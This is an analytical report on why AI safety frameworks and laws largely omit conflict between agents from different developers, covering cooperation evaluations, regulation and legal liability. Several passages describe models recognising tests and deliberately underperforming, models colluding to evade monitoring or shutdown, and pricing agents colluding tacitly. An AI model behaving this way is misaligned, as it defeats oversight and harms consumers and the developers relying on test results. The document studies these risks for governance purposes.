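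### Tilli's case against another prisoner's dilemma

Cecilia Elena Tilli, who helps run research and grants at a charity that funds work on cooperation between AI systems, thinks that classical games are the wrong basis for safety evaluations. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, she makes four main criticisms:

- Simple games are easy to score but hard to generalise from. In complex ones, testers struggle to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
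- Behaviour depends heavily on how testers frame a game, and models have probably seen the famous games in training.
- Current agents may not pursue goals competently. A model that cooperates because it hasn't noticed how to gain by defecting could give false reassurance.
- Models may recognise the game as a test and behave differently.

Han and colleagues' results support the criticism about framing. The criticism about incompetence has probably weakened as models have improved. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's last-round defections in Affonso's study look like competent strategic play.

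Developers now pay more attention to whether models recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for one stage of training recommend tracking this and setting "specific blocking thresholds", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Cooperation games are particularly easy to recognise as tests, because a prisoner's dilemma with numbered payoffs is unlike most customer requests. If a model behaved well only when it recognised the game, the developer could not use its high score to predict its behaviour elsewhere.

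Tilli proposes that researchers stop treating the outcome of a whole simulated conflict as the evaluation. They should find out which properties of agents lead to good or bad outcomes, and separately measure how far a given agent has them. Participants at a 2025 retreat contributed to her list of 27 properties, which she sorts into five groups:

| Group | Properties | Example of a question for testers |
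|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Alignment, altruism, positional preferences, impartiality, discounting of the future | Would the agent accept a loss to end up ahead of its partner? |
| Modelling itself and others | Theory of mind, assessing others' trustworthiness, self-awareness, baseline assumptions | What does it assume about a partner it knows nothing about? |
| Communication and commitments | Transparency, credibility, trustworthiness, persuasiveness, coerciveness, deception | Does it keep a promise when doing so is costly? |
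| Norms | Accountability, normative competence, normative compliance, sanctioning others, establishing institutions | Does it act as though its reputation will matter later? |
| Strategy | Goal-directedness, consistency, rationality, finding equilibria, finding improvements for all sides, assessing coalitions, exploitability | How easily can another agent take advantage of it? |

Testers could study promise-keeping, for instance, by having an agent promise to deliver some code, reserve a delivery slot or keep a client's figures private. They would gradually increase what the agent gives up by keeping the promise and record when it breaks it. Because these look like ordinary tasks, they give the agent fewer signs that it is being tested. Consistent results across all three would also be more convincing than a cooperation rate from one game.

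This approach handles some of the measurement problems better than others. The invented model that cooperates with copies but not with other models may lack impartiality, which testers could investigate directly. Tilli still expects some properties to appear only with certain partners. She also does not claim that any listed property is desirable in itself, because its effects depend on the agent's other properties and on how people use it. Researchers would therefore still have to distinguish useful credibility from credible threats.

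Tilli's approach might support a limited inability argument. An agent that can't use threats effectively, even when testers push it to, is unlikely to succeed at extortion. But developers have strong commercial reasons to build persuasive and strategically skilled agents, and Tilli doubts that regulators can do much about some of these properties. The argument would probably fail once agents became good negotiators.

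The connection between properties and outcomes also needs much more evidence. Tilli's example, the GovSim prompt that made agents use resources more sustainably, is useful, but 27 properties can combine in many ways. She acknowledges that earlier work might become obsolete if the list has missing or badly defined properties, and suggests continuing to use simulations to check predictions. A developer writing a threshold today would have tests for some of the properties but little basis for deciding how much of each is safe.

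### Which remedies a developer controls

Developers also need a planned response for when a model reaches a threshold. The standard protections against misuse of a dangerous capability are access limits, classifiers and security for the model's weights. All twelve frameworks that METR compared include protections for deployed models, and eleven include security for weights.

Developers can install these protections without an agreement with anyone else, and can test some of them directly. Anthropic set out to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological classifiers. It wanted the method to match the combined efforts of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run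 since April.

A developer can control a safeguard and still not use it properly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not cover contractors' traffic for eleven months. Still, Anthropic could have prevented this lapse without another company's help.

The candidates for reducing conflict depend much more on other people:

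| Safeguard | What it does | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Restrict a dangerous ability to vetted users | Who may use its model and for what |
| Classifiers | Block harmful requests and answers | The classifier and where it runs |
| Weight security | Makes it harder to steal the model | Its own systems, though it may need state help against the best hackers |
| Retraining | Makes the agent less likely to threaten or break agreements | The training of its own agent, but not its partner's |
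| Commitment and mediation mechanisms | Make promises enforceable or let a third party choose | The tools it builds, but not whether others use or enforce them |
| Limits on shared resources | Stop agents from taking more than a resource can sustain | Its own agents' use |
| Human referral | Makes the agent ask a person before a serious step | The feature and its default setting, but rarely the person who answers |

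A developer's most direct option is to retrain the agent. But an agent that gives way more easily may lose money for its owner, who can switch to a tougher model. The developer also has to check the retrained agent with the same imperfect tests. Training the agent on those tests may improve its score more than its behaviour with real partners.

In CoopEval, contracts and mediators that the experiment enforced made selfish models much more cooperative. Outside an experiment, a marketplace could require every agent to post a deposit that it loses if it breaks a contract. A developer could build support for such deposits into its own agent, but couldn't make a rival's customer accept them.

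The owner of the shared lake could close the fishery after each agent had taken 25 tonnes. A developer that limited only its own agent, though, might leave more fish for a less restrained competitor. Limits work better when whoever runs the resource sets them, such as a fishing authority or a cloud company that caps how many requests each agent may send.

Human referral suits the border crisis well in principle. A developer could make its agent stop and ask an official before it recommends force, but the government would decide whether that official has the time, information and authority to disagree. The government may also be tempted to turn referral off if the rival's agent can act within seconds.

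Developers can also limit access to guard against some conflicts, by barring customers from using their agents where escalation would be catastrophic. But customers may resist. In February 2026, when Anthropic's rules barred the use of its models for autonomous lethal activities, the US defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its usage policies, The Indian Express reported.

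This lack of control probably made developers less willing to include conflict in their frameworks. If a developer set a threshold that it could only meet with other companies' help, it might have to hold back its own model while other agents remained in conflict. But missing safeguards can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's early policy left the protections for its higher safety levels largely undefined, and a developer could have done the same for conflict.

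### Capability evaluations have similar flaws

Advocates of cooperation evaluations can fairly reply that developers don't hold dangerous-capability evaluations to such a high standard. Many of those tests, including Anthropic's quick biology tests, no longer produce clear results.

Anthropic's tests of AI research have a similar problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is, says the company's best task-based evaluations have saturated, meaning that models score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. According to Zinner, the research threshold concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. That is much harder to observe than whether a model can finish a coding task.

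Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in the arguments as well as the tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its models, but METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

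A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it, which can also undermine an inability argument. Anthropic acknowledges in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise evaluations more often, and have stronger covert abilities, than it believes. Training on demonstrations can expose some hidden abilities, but Clymer and colleagues warn that a sufficiently advanced model might resist that too.

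Imperfect measurement doesn't disqualify a test, but an unclear result is harder to act on when the test measures cooperation than when it measures a dangerous capability. If a developer can't tell whether a model could help build a weapon, it can assume that the model can, then add classifiers and restrict access. This costs money and annoys some legitimate users, but it makes the feared harm less likely. A developer with an unclear cooperation result has no similarly safe assumption to make, because training the model to yield more could expose its users to extortion, and training it to be firmer could make disputes worse.

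OpenAI's recent rules weaken the objection to cooperation scores, which was stronger when developers relied mainly on models being unable to cause serious harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to customers. It also says that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment, so it adds monitoring and sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what a model can reach. OpenAI therefore accepts evidence about a model's tendencies that falls short of proof, because other protections can catch some failures.

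A developer could use cooperation scores in the same way, but the other protections would cover less. A sandbox can contain an experiment between agents before release, but not a dispute between agents that two companies' customers are already using. Each developer's monitoring would normally show only its own agent's side of that dispute.

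## Government demand

Governments have mostly asked about weapons and cyberattacks, which may help explain why developers built tests for those dangers into their frameworks. They have asked less about what happens when different companies' agents interact. A government institute with access to several companies' models could test this, which no developer can easily do alone.

### What a security agency could ask

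Security agencies were working on weapons and cyberattacks long before language models could help with either. They also hold information that companies lack. OpenAI, for example, can't fully study whether its models help with nuclear weapons, because doing so requires classified information. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that only governments can run evaluations related to national security, since these depend on very sensitive knowledge.

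An agency can also ask one developer a specific question, such as whether its new model would help a non-expert make a nerve agent. The developer provides the model, the agency tests it, and both know that the developer would have to fix any problem. If the agency instead asked whether AI agents built on the model escalate disputes with other companies' agents, it would need those agents too, and a bad result might not show which developer should change its product.

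Defence and foreign ministries have studied escalation for decades, and competition authorities investigate cartels. But a defence ministry may also buy AI agents, and may care more about whether an agent helps its own side than about how the agent affects both sides. Competition authorities usually deal with companies that are already trading, so they have had less reason to ask for a test before a model's release.

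### The US order of 2023

President Biden signed an order on AI on 30 October 2023, which the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples of such risks:

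- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- allowing a model to evade human control through deception or concealment

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block these uses, because the definition was based on the model's underlying abilities, as were developers' own tests. The definition would have been a poor fit for conflict between agents, where the danger usually lies in how a model uses ordinary abilities.

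According to the law firm Covington's summary, *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), Biden's executive order on AI required red-teaming of certain dual-use models and reports to the federal government. It also gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to develop and start carrying out a plan for evaluation tools and testbeds. The Energy Department oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already employed people who could judge whether a model's answers were dangerous.

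### The UK institute's remit

In June 2023 the UK's science department had a single AI researcher, as the AI Safety Institute recalled in a progress report a year later. The government announced the institute that November, around the time of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The founding paper set four priorities for early evaluations:

| Priority | Examples |
|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Help with cybercrime, chemical or biological science, or large-scale disinformation |
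| Societal impacts | Manipulation, bias, discrimination and effects on democracy |
| System safety and security | Ways around a model's safeguards, and theft of its weights |
| Loss of control | Deceiving operators, replicating autonomously and adapting to human attempts to intervene |

None of the four refers to conflict between agents. The paper's research plans come closer, because they include ways to measure "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects of integrating AI into society". For misuse, the AI Safety Institute planned to measure how much more AI would help bad actors than existing tools such as internet search, much as developers do.

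On 2 November 2023, leaders of governments including the UK, the US and Japan met leaders of companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to discuss safety testing (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute* reports an agreement that governments would work with the companies to test models before and after deployment. The AI Safety Institute, after almost eight months in operation, announced in its third progress report that it had begun testing advanced systems for potentially harmful capabilities before deployment.

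The institute could not block a release. Its founding paper says that it is not a regulator, will not declare any system safe and will not take responsibility for release decisions. It could give developers results and expert advice, but whether a bad result had consequences depended on the developers' own frameworks.

The founding paper also proposes the institute as a trusted intermediary between companies, because competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what they share. An intermediary with early access to several developers' models could run their agents against each other before any of them reached customers. Some of the institute's staff already understand the subject, including Sid Black, who co-wrote the 2026 study in which agents withheld information they could have shared at no loss to themselves. But the institute's founding remit did not include evaluating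 conflict, and the study was not part of any release decision.

### Narrower American demand since 2025

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The UK institute became the AI Security Institute the following month (Longterm Wiki, *UK AI Safety Institute*). The renaming is weak evidence that its work changed, since Black's study of cooperation appeared afterwards.

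The change is clearer in the United States, where the Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattack. It also describes earlier agreements for Anthropic and OpenAI to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not cover every leading developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

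On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which focuses on cybersecurity. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) links the order to Anthropic's decision in April to limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that the order calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' cyber capabilities. Officials would use this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government 30 days to examine such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners.

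The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service warns that the order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or officials define the covered models too narrowly. But officials have sometimes gone beyond requests. According to the same briefing, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

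Federal demand in 2026 is narrower than in 2023, when that year's order also covered biological weapons and loss of control. It is also closer to the agencies' own expertise, because the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence and computer security, leads the benchmarking. Neither order gives officials a reason to ask how a model treats other companies' agents.

### Two lists in the EU Code

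European rules do mention such conflicts. The EU published its voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, treats AI conflict in a different way from weapons. Appendix 1.4 lists four "specified systemic risks" that signatories must always assess:

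- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The last two of the ten propensities listed in Appendix 1.3.2 of the Code are "colluding" with other AI models or systems and "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems". Appendix 1.3.3 lists interactions with other AI systems among its contextual factors. The Code classifies all of these as potential *sources* of systemic risk, and signatories have much more discretion over sources than over specified risks.

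The signatory first lists risks that its model might pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It then analyses the nature and sources of those risks and decides which are systemic. It might ask, for example, whether conflict between trading agents could threaten economic security. If the signatory concludes that a risk is not systemic, it has no further duty to assess that risk.

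| Step | Four specified risks | Conflict with other AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | Always | Consider conflict as a possible source, then decide whether a systemic risk follows |
| Write scenarios, evaluate the model and estimate the harm | Always | Only if the signatory identifies a systemic risk |
| Define measurable tiers based on capabilities | Always | Only if it identifies a systemic risk, and it can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |
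| Hold back the model while the risk is unacceptable | Always | Only if it identifies a systemic risk |

To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products and services built on a model. A reluctant signatory could easily argue that a tendency to defect fails the first condition, since GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, defected in almost every round of Affonso's games. An advocate could answer that customers will trust only advanced agents to handle large contracts or give military advice, where a defection does the most damage. The Code also counts speed, chain reactions and irreversible harm towards a finding of systemic risk, and a fast-moving conflict could involve all three.

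A signatory that did find a systemic risk would have suitable ways to assess it. Samwald and colleagues allow evaluations of propensities and effects as well as capabilities, and they accept simulations as a method. They permit other criteria where capability tiers don't work, so a signatory would not have to force a cooperation score into a capability threshold. Their examples of safety measures include "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents.

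The assessment can cover collusion more easily than conflict. If two models help each other avoid monitoring or shutdown, they contribute to loss of control, which every signatory has to assess. In the border crisis, however, both agents may follow their governments' instructions throughout, in which case the resulting war would not count as loss of control.

There is some evidence that the mandatory list changed what developers cover. OpenAI put manipulation and loss of control in its document on Californian and EU obligations rather than among its tracked categories. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code was published. This timing is consistent with the Code having influenced the change, but Google DeepMind may have planned it anyway.

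It is harder to tell whether any signatory has acted on the conflict item. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't include conflict between agents in their frameworks' risk lists, but a company can consider it as a source of risk without listing it. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must send a report on how they identified the risks to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these developers. The Office could use those reports to see whether a company examined conflict and why it went no further.

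### Which conflicts California's law would cover

California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. Under the statute, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

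- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human supervision, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

OpenAI's document on its legal obligations uses the same harm figures. To qualify under the statute, a conflict between agents has to reach one of them and also involve conduct on the list:

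| Conflict | Listed conduct? | Enough harm from one incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised agent extorts thousands of companies | Yes, extortion | Perhaps, if all the threats count as one incident |
| An unsupervised agent sabotages a rival's systems | Yes, if it uses a cyberattack | Yes, if it disables a large hospital network, for example |
| Two governments' agents escalate a border crisis | Probably not, if officials make the decisions | Yes |
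| Pricing agents form a cartel | No | Irrelevant without listed conduct |
| Agents exhaust a shared fishery | No, unless they steal the fish | Very unlikely |

Whether extortion meets the statute's loss threshold could depend on how a court counts incidents. Suppose an agent threatens 10,000 companies and each pays $120,000. If the campaign is one incident, the total loss of $1.2 billion is enough. If each threat is a separate incident, the largest loss is $120,000, far below the threshold. The statute's definitions don't include "single incident". A coordinated campaign by one agent seems a good candidate, but similar threats made independently by thousands of customers' agents would be a much weaker one.

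Broken agreements mostly fall outside the list. An agent that stops delivering goods because it found a better price may breach a contract, but it has not obviously committed a listed crime. Theft by false pretense might cover an agent that obtains goods with a promise it never planned to keep. Investigators would need evidence of what the agent was planning when it made the promise, which a cooperation rate alone would not provide.

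The border crisis has a weak case under California's statute, although it had the strongest case under OpenAI's five criteria. An agent that recommends a strike has given bad advice, and the officials who accept it are at least nominally supervising. If an agent launched weapons itself without meaningful supervision, its conduct might count as murder or assault. However, the statute also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so it would probably not cover a lawful US military operation even then.

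Even if a conflict met the definition, the law would not require developers to run a cooperation evaluation. The thresholds it calls for concern capabilities, so a company worried about extortion could measure how persuasive its model is or how well it can hack, without testing how often it makes threats when it could negotiate fairly.

Under the law, the attorney general can also seek civil penalties from a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, including commitments on risks it added voluntarily. A threshold for conflict would therefore be a more credible promise than before the law, but it would also expose the company to legal liability based on a test that nobody has standardised. That gives a cautious company a reason to keep such tests in its research papers and out of its framework.

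### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, so the same conflicts would qualify there. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also excludes falls in the value of equity from property damage, so if competing trading agents set off a stock market crash, the fall in share prices alone would not meet the $1 billion threshold.

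Illinois enacted SB 315 in early July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the law's main addition as an annual independent third-party audit, starting in 2028. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that preceded the final vote, the auditor reports whether the developer has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. An auditor could catch a company that skipped a biology test it had promised, but would have little basis for objecting that the framework does not cover conflict.

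All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a national standard in practice, because developers sell the same models everywhere. OpenAI supports this approach and calls it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The shared template makes compliance simpler, but the other two laws also omit any risk that California's definition leaves out.

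### Did the laws create the tests?

The dates make it unlikely that legislation created dangerous-capability evaluations:

| Date | Developers and evaluators | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 after outside tests | |
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues propose using test results in release decisions | |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first policy | |
| October and November 2023 | | Biden signs his order; the UK announces its institute |
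| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first framework | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its first framework | Governments host the Seoul commitments |
| January 2025 | | Trump rescinds Biden's order |
| July 2025 | | The EU publishes its Code |
| September 2025 | | California enacts SB 53 |
| March to July 2026 | | New York amends the RAISE Act; Trump signs his order; Illinois enacts SB 315 |

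Lawmakers have described the sequence the same way. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice. It wanted more consistent reporting across companies. The New York State Senate used almost the same words. When the UK announced its institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, where outsiders could not verify the results.

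People carried some of these ideas into government. Jade Leung, who co-wrote the May 2023 paper while at OpenAI, joined the UK AI Safety Institute that October and later became its chief technology officer, according to the institute. Markus Anderljung, who also co-wrote the paper, vice-chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU Code. These moves make copying more plausible than independent invention, though they don't prove that the paper determined the rules.

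Developers may also have acted because they expected regulation. OpenAI published its framework seven weeks after Biden's order, and Google DeepMind published its own in the month of the Seoul summit. A company that already has a policy can offer it to lawmakers as a model and perhaps avoid stricter rules. The dates fit that motive but don't prove it, and Anthropic published its policy before both the order and the Bletchley summit.

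Developers' actions after Trump rescinded Biden's order are better evidence. Anthropic activated its stricter biological safeguards four months later, and OpenAI applied its own to ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Developers clearly did not need that order to act, though forthcoming European rules may have kept up the pressure. Governments probably had more influence on how good the tests became, by providing expertise and outside checks, and on whether developers could later abandon them. In February 2026, Anthropic was able to drop its pledge to pause, but California law requires it to keep publishing a framework.

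Weak government demand therefore only partly explains why frameworks leave out conflict between agents, and it is to some extent a result of that omission. California and New York built on what developers were already doing, and no developer had a conflict threshold for them to copy. The drafters of the EU Code went beyond existing practice and included conflict, but let each signatory decide whether it matters. They could remove that discretion by moving conflict to the list of specified risks. Under the present rules, however, signatories would then have to define its risk tiers in terms of capabilities, which are a poor guide to whether an agent will start a conflict.

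## Attribution of harm and who gains from prevention

A conflict between agents from different developers is harder to trace to one company than an attacker's misuse of a single model. That may have made developers less interested in testing for conflict, because each developer would get less of the blame and could prevent less of the harm by improving its own agents. This explanation is an inference from developers' incentives, and it fits some conflicts much better than others.

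### Two models and a port

When a novice uses a model to make a weapon, investigators can read the conversation and ask what the model added, much as testers do when they measure uplift. Other people may share the blame, but investigators have only one model to examine.

Suppose two haulage companies, Alder and Birch, use agents from different developers to book unloading slots at a port. Alder tells its agent that its lorries must never wait, so the agent books more slots than it needs. Birch tells its agent not to let rivals shut it out, so the agent sends thousands of requests a minute to catch any slot that comes free. Alder's agent does the same to protect its bookings, and the two agents' requests crash the booking system. A medical supplier with no agent of its own loses $100,000 worth of refrigerated drugs.

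Investigators could replay these events, changing one thing each time. Suppose they find that any one of five changes would have prevented the crash: a calmer model from either developer, gentler instructions from either haulage company, or a limit on requests at the port. Then each of these five parties could have prevented the whole loss. How much Alder's agent contributed to the loss depends on which agent it was dealing with.

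Responsibility is already unclear when only one agent is involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that harms are hard to trace to specific design choices, and that developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts and had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make them fail. One researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a secret and then to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so with her approval it reset its whole email account and lost access to its mail. The researcher, the owner who had set Ash up and the company that supplied the model all contributed, and Shapira and colleagues leave open who should answer for such harm.

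### What courts could do

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) identifies three parts of a legal claim that become difficult when the agents belong to different owners:

- Proximate cause, meaning a close enough link between someone's conduct and the harm. A small failure can spread through a network of agents that each behave well.
- Intent. Agents can end up colluding although nobody planned it.
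- Product defect. An attacker can combine several models that all work as designed.

In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan (2026) describes an agent built by company X that hands part of a task to company Y's agent, which then calls on company Z's. An employer is liable for what its employees do because it authorised their work, but here no person chose the combination of agents. Courts could treat the three companies as joint wrongdoers, but they would need a record of what the agents passed to one another, and most systems don't keep one. Since January 2026, a Californian law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but Srinivasan points out that the law doesn't settle how to divide liability among several companies.

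The port case is easier in one respect. Alder and Birch each chose an agent and gave it instructions, so a court could determine whom each agent was acting for. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists that question first for any act by an agent.

Lack of intent may not be a serious obstacle either. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want courts to ask whether the people and companies behind an agent took reasonable care. The medical supplier would then not have to prove that either agent meant to crash the system. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a developer should not escape liability for negligence merely because the harm happened in a new way.

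These proposals help a court decide who was at fault, but it would still have to divide the loss. Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI* that tort law has long had ways to do this. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes a rule under which a defendant with at least 51% of the fault may have to pay the whole loss if the others can't pay. For a $100,000 loss, a defendant with 60% of the fault might pay all of it, while one with 30% would pay no more than $30,000. If a jury divided the fault for the port crash equally among the five parties, each would owe $20,000, so no developer would pay more than a fifth of the cost of a crash it could have prevented. The medical supplier would go without the share of any party that couldn't pay.

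A court might also decide that the developers should pay very little. Kolt (2026), in the Notre Dame Law Review, warns that if liability depends on who is to blame, companies may try to avoid liability by pointing to their agents' autonomy. A preprint of the article, *Governing AI Agents* (2025), suggests looking instead at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. At the port, this might well be the operator, which could have limited requests cheaply.

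Srinivasan recommends requiring companies to log every exchange between agents and to give each agent a verifiable identity that links it to its developer. These measures would help investigators establish what happened at the port, but not how to divide a loss that any of the five parties could have prevented. One of Srinivasan's suggested rules would presume that the developer of the agent that assigned the work is mainly responsible, but neither haulage company's agent was working for the other. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) is more optimistic about liability for groups of agents, because company law already holds a firm liable as a single entity. This approach suits agents working on a common project better than it suits competitors.

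### High prices that nobody agreed on

Price collusion is a well-studied harm that requires several parties but can occur without any of them planning it. Firms collude tacitly when they keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Tacit collusion alone does not violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) explains that courts have declined to impose liability for it partly because it closely resembles firms independently taking their rivals into account.

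Pricing software can produce the same result. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews experiments in which simple learning algorithms came to charge high prices without communicating, and punished rivals that undercut them. A study of German petrol stations found that margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Investigators who looked only at a station whose rival had no such software would have missed the problem.

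Lee tested what happens when the sellers use different models. Four AI agents each sold a similar product for 200 rounds. They couldn't communicate and were told to maximise long-run profit. Lee used the cheapest available models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek and ran each combination 20 times. In the table, 0% means the sellers earned what they would under ordinary competition, and 100% means they earned as much as a cartel would.

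| Sellers in the market | Share of the extra cartel profit |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One each of Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and GPT | 2% |

Markets with four GPT sellers scored −15%, but not because the sellers competed hard. Their prices mostly drifted so high that they lost customers.

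DeepSeek's model seems fairly harmless when it competes only with copies of itself. But in the market shared with Gemini, the DeepSeek sellers captured 87% of the extra profit available to them, while the Gemini sellers captured 59%. Gemini started at a high price, and DeepSeek settled slightly below it and took more of the sales. A court would therefore identify a different seller depending on whether it looked for the one that led prices up or the one that gained most.

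The figures for particular models will soon be out of date, and a different prompt could change them. Once Lee allows for the number of comparisons, most of the differences between mixed markets and same-model markets are also too uncertain to rely on individually. DeepSeek's lead over Gemini in their shared market is better supported. DeepSeek was ahead in 14 runs, behind in one and level in five.

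Lawyers could focus on firms' choice of software instead. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) proposes that firms that knowingly adopt pricing algorithms that behave alike could be guilty of illegal collusion. This approach would hold those firms responsible, but it would not cover markets where firms use different models that together keep prices high.

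Whoever runs the market may be able to do more to prevent collusion than any one developer. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that in the experiments of *Institutional AI* (2026), telling agents not to collude had no measurable effect, but outside enforcement with penalties reduced collusion.

### What one developer can prevent

Suppose a developer supplies 40% of all agents, agents meet at random, and every meeting currently ends in conflict. The developer could prevent some of these conflicts by making its own agents peaceful. How many depends on whether it takes one aggressive agent or two to start a conflict.

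| Who meets | Share of meetings | If one aggressor is enough | If it takes two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the developer's agents | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | Prevented | Prevented |
| One of its agents and one other | 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% | Not prevented | Prevented |
| Two agents from other developers | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Total prevented | | 16% | 64% |

Sabotage usually takes only one aggressor, while a price war or an escalating series of threats is more likely to take two, because it ends if one side stops responding.

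Smaller developers have even less to gain. A developer whose share of agents is *s* prevents *s*² of conflicts if one aggressor is enough to start a conflict, and 1 − (1 − *s*)² if two are needed. With a 10% share, it prevents 1% of conflicts in the first case and 19% in the second.

These formulas also show when developers would benefit from acting together. Suppose a second developer supplies 30% of agents. If one aggressor is enough to cause harm, the first developer acting alone would prevent 16% of the harm, and the second acting alone would prevent 9%. Together they would prevent 49% (0.7 × 0.7), because meetings between their agents would become peaceful too. Each therefore has a good reason to act if it can count on the other to do the same.

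If a conflict requires two aggressors, the second developer could prevent 51% of conflicts by acting alone, but only another 27% if the larger one has already acted. It may therefore prefer to wait and let its competitor pay. Prevention also benefits other developers' customers, who paid nothing for it. If both sides of a conflict lose the same amount, these customers would have borne 37.5% of the losses that the larger developer prevents by acting alone. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes this as a public-goods problem, in which a company that invests in the safety of the whole system pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit.

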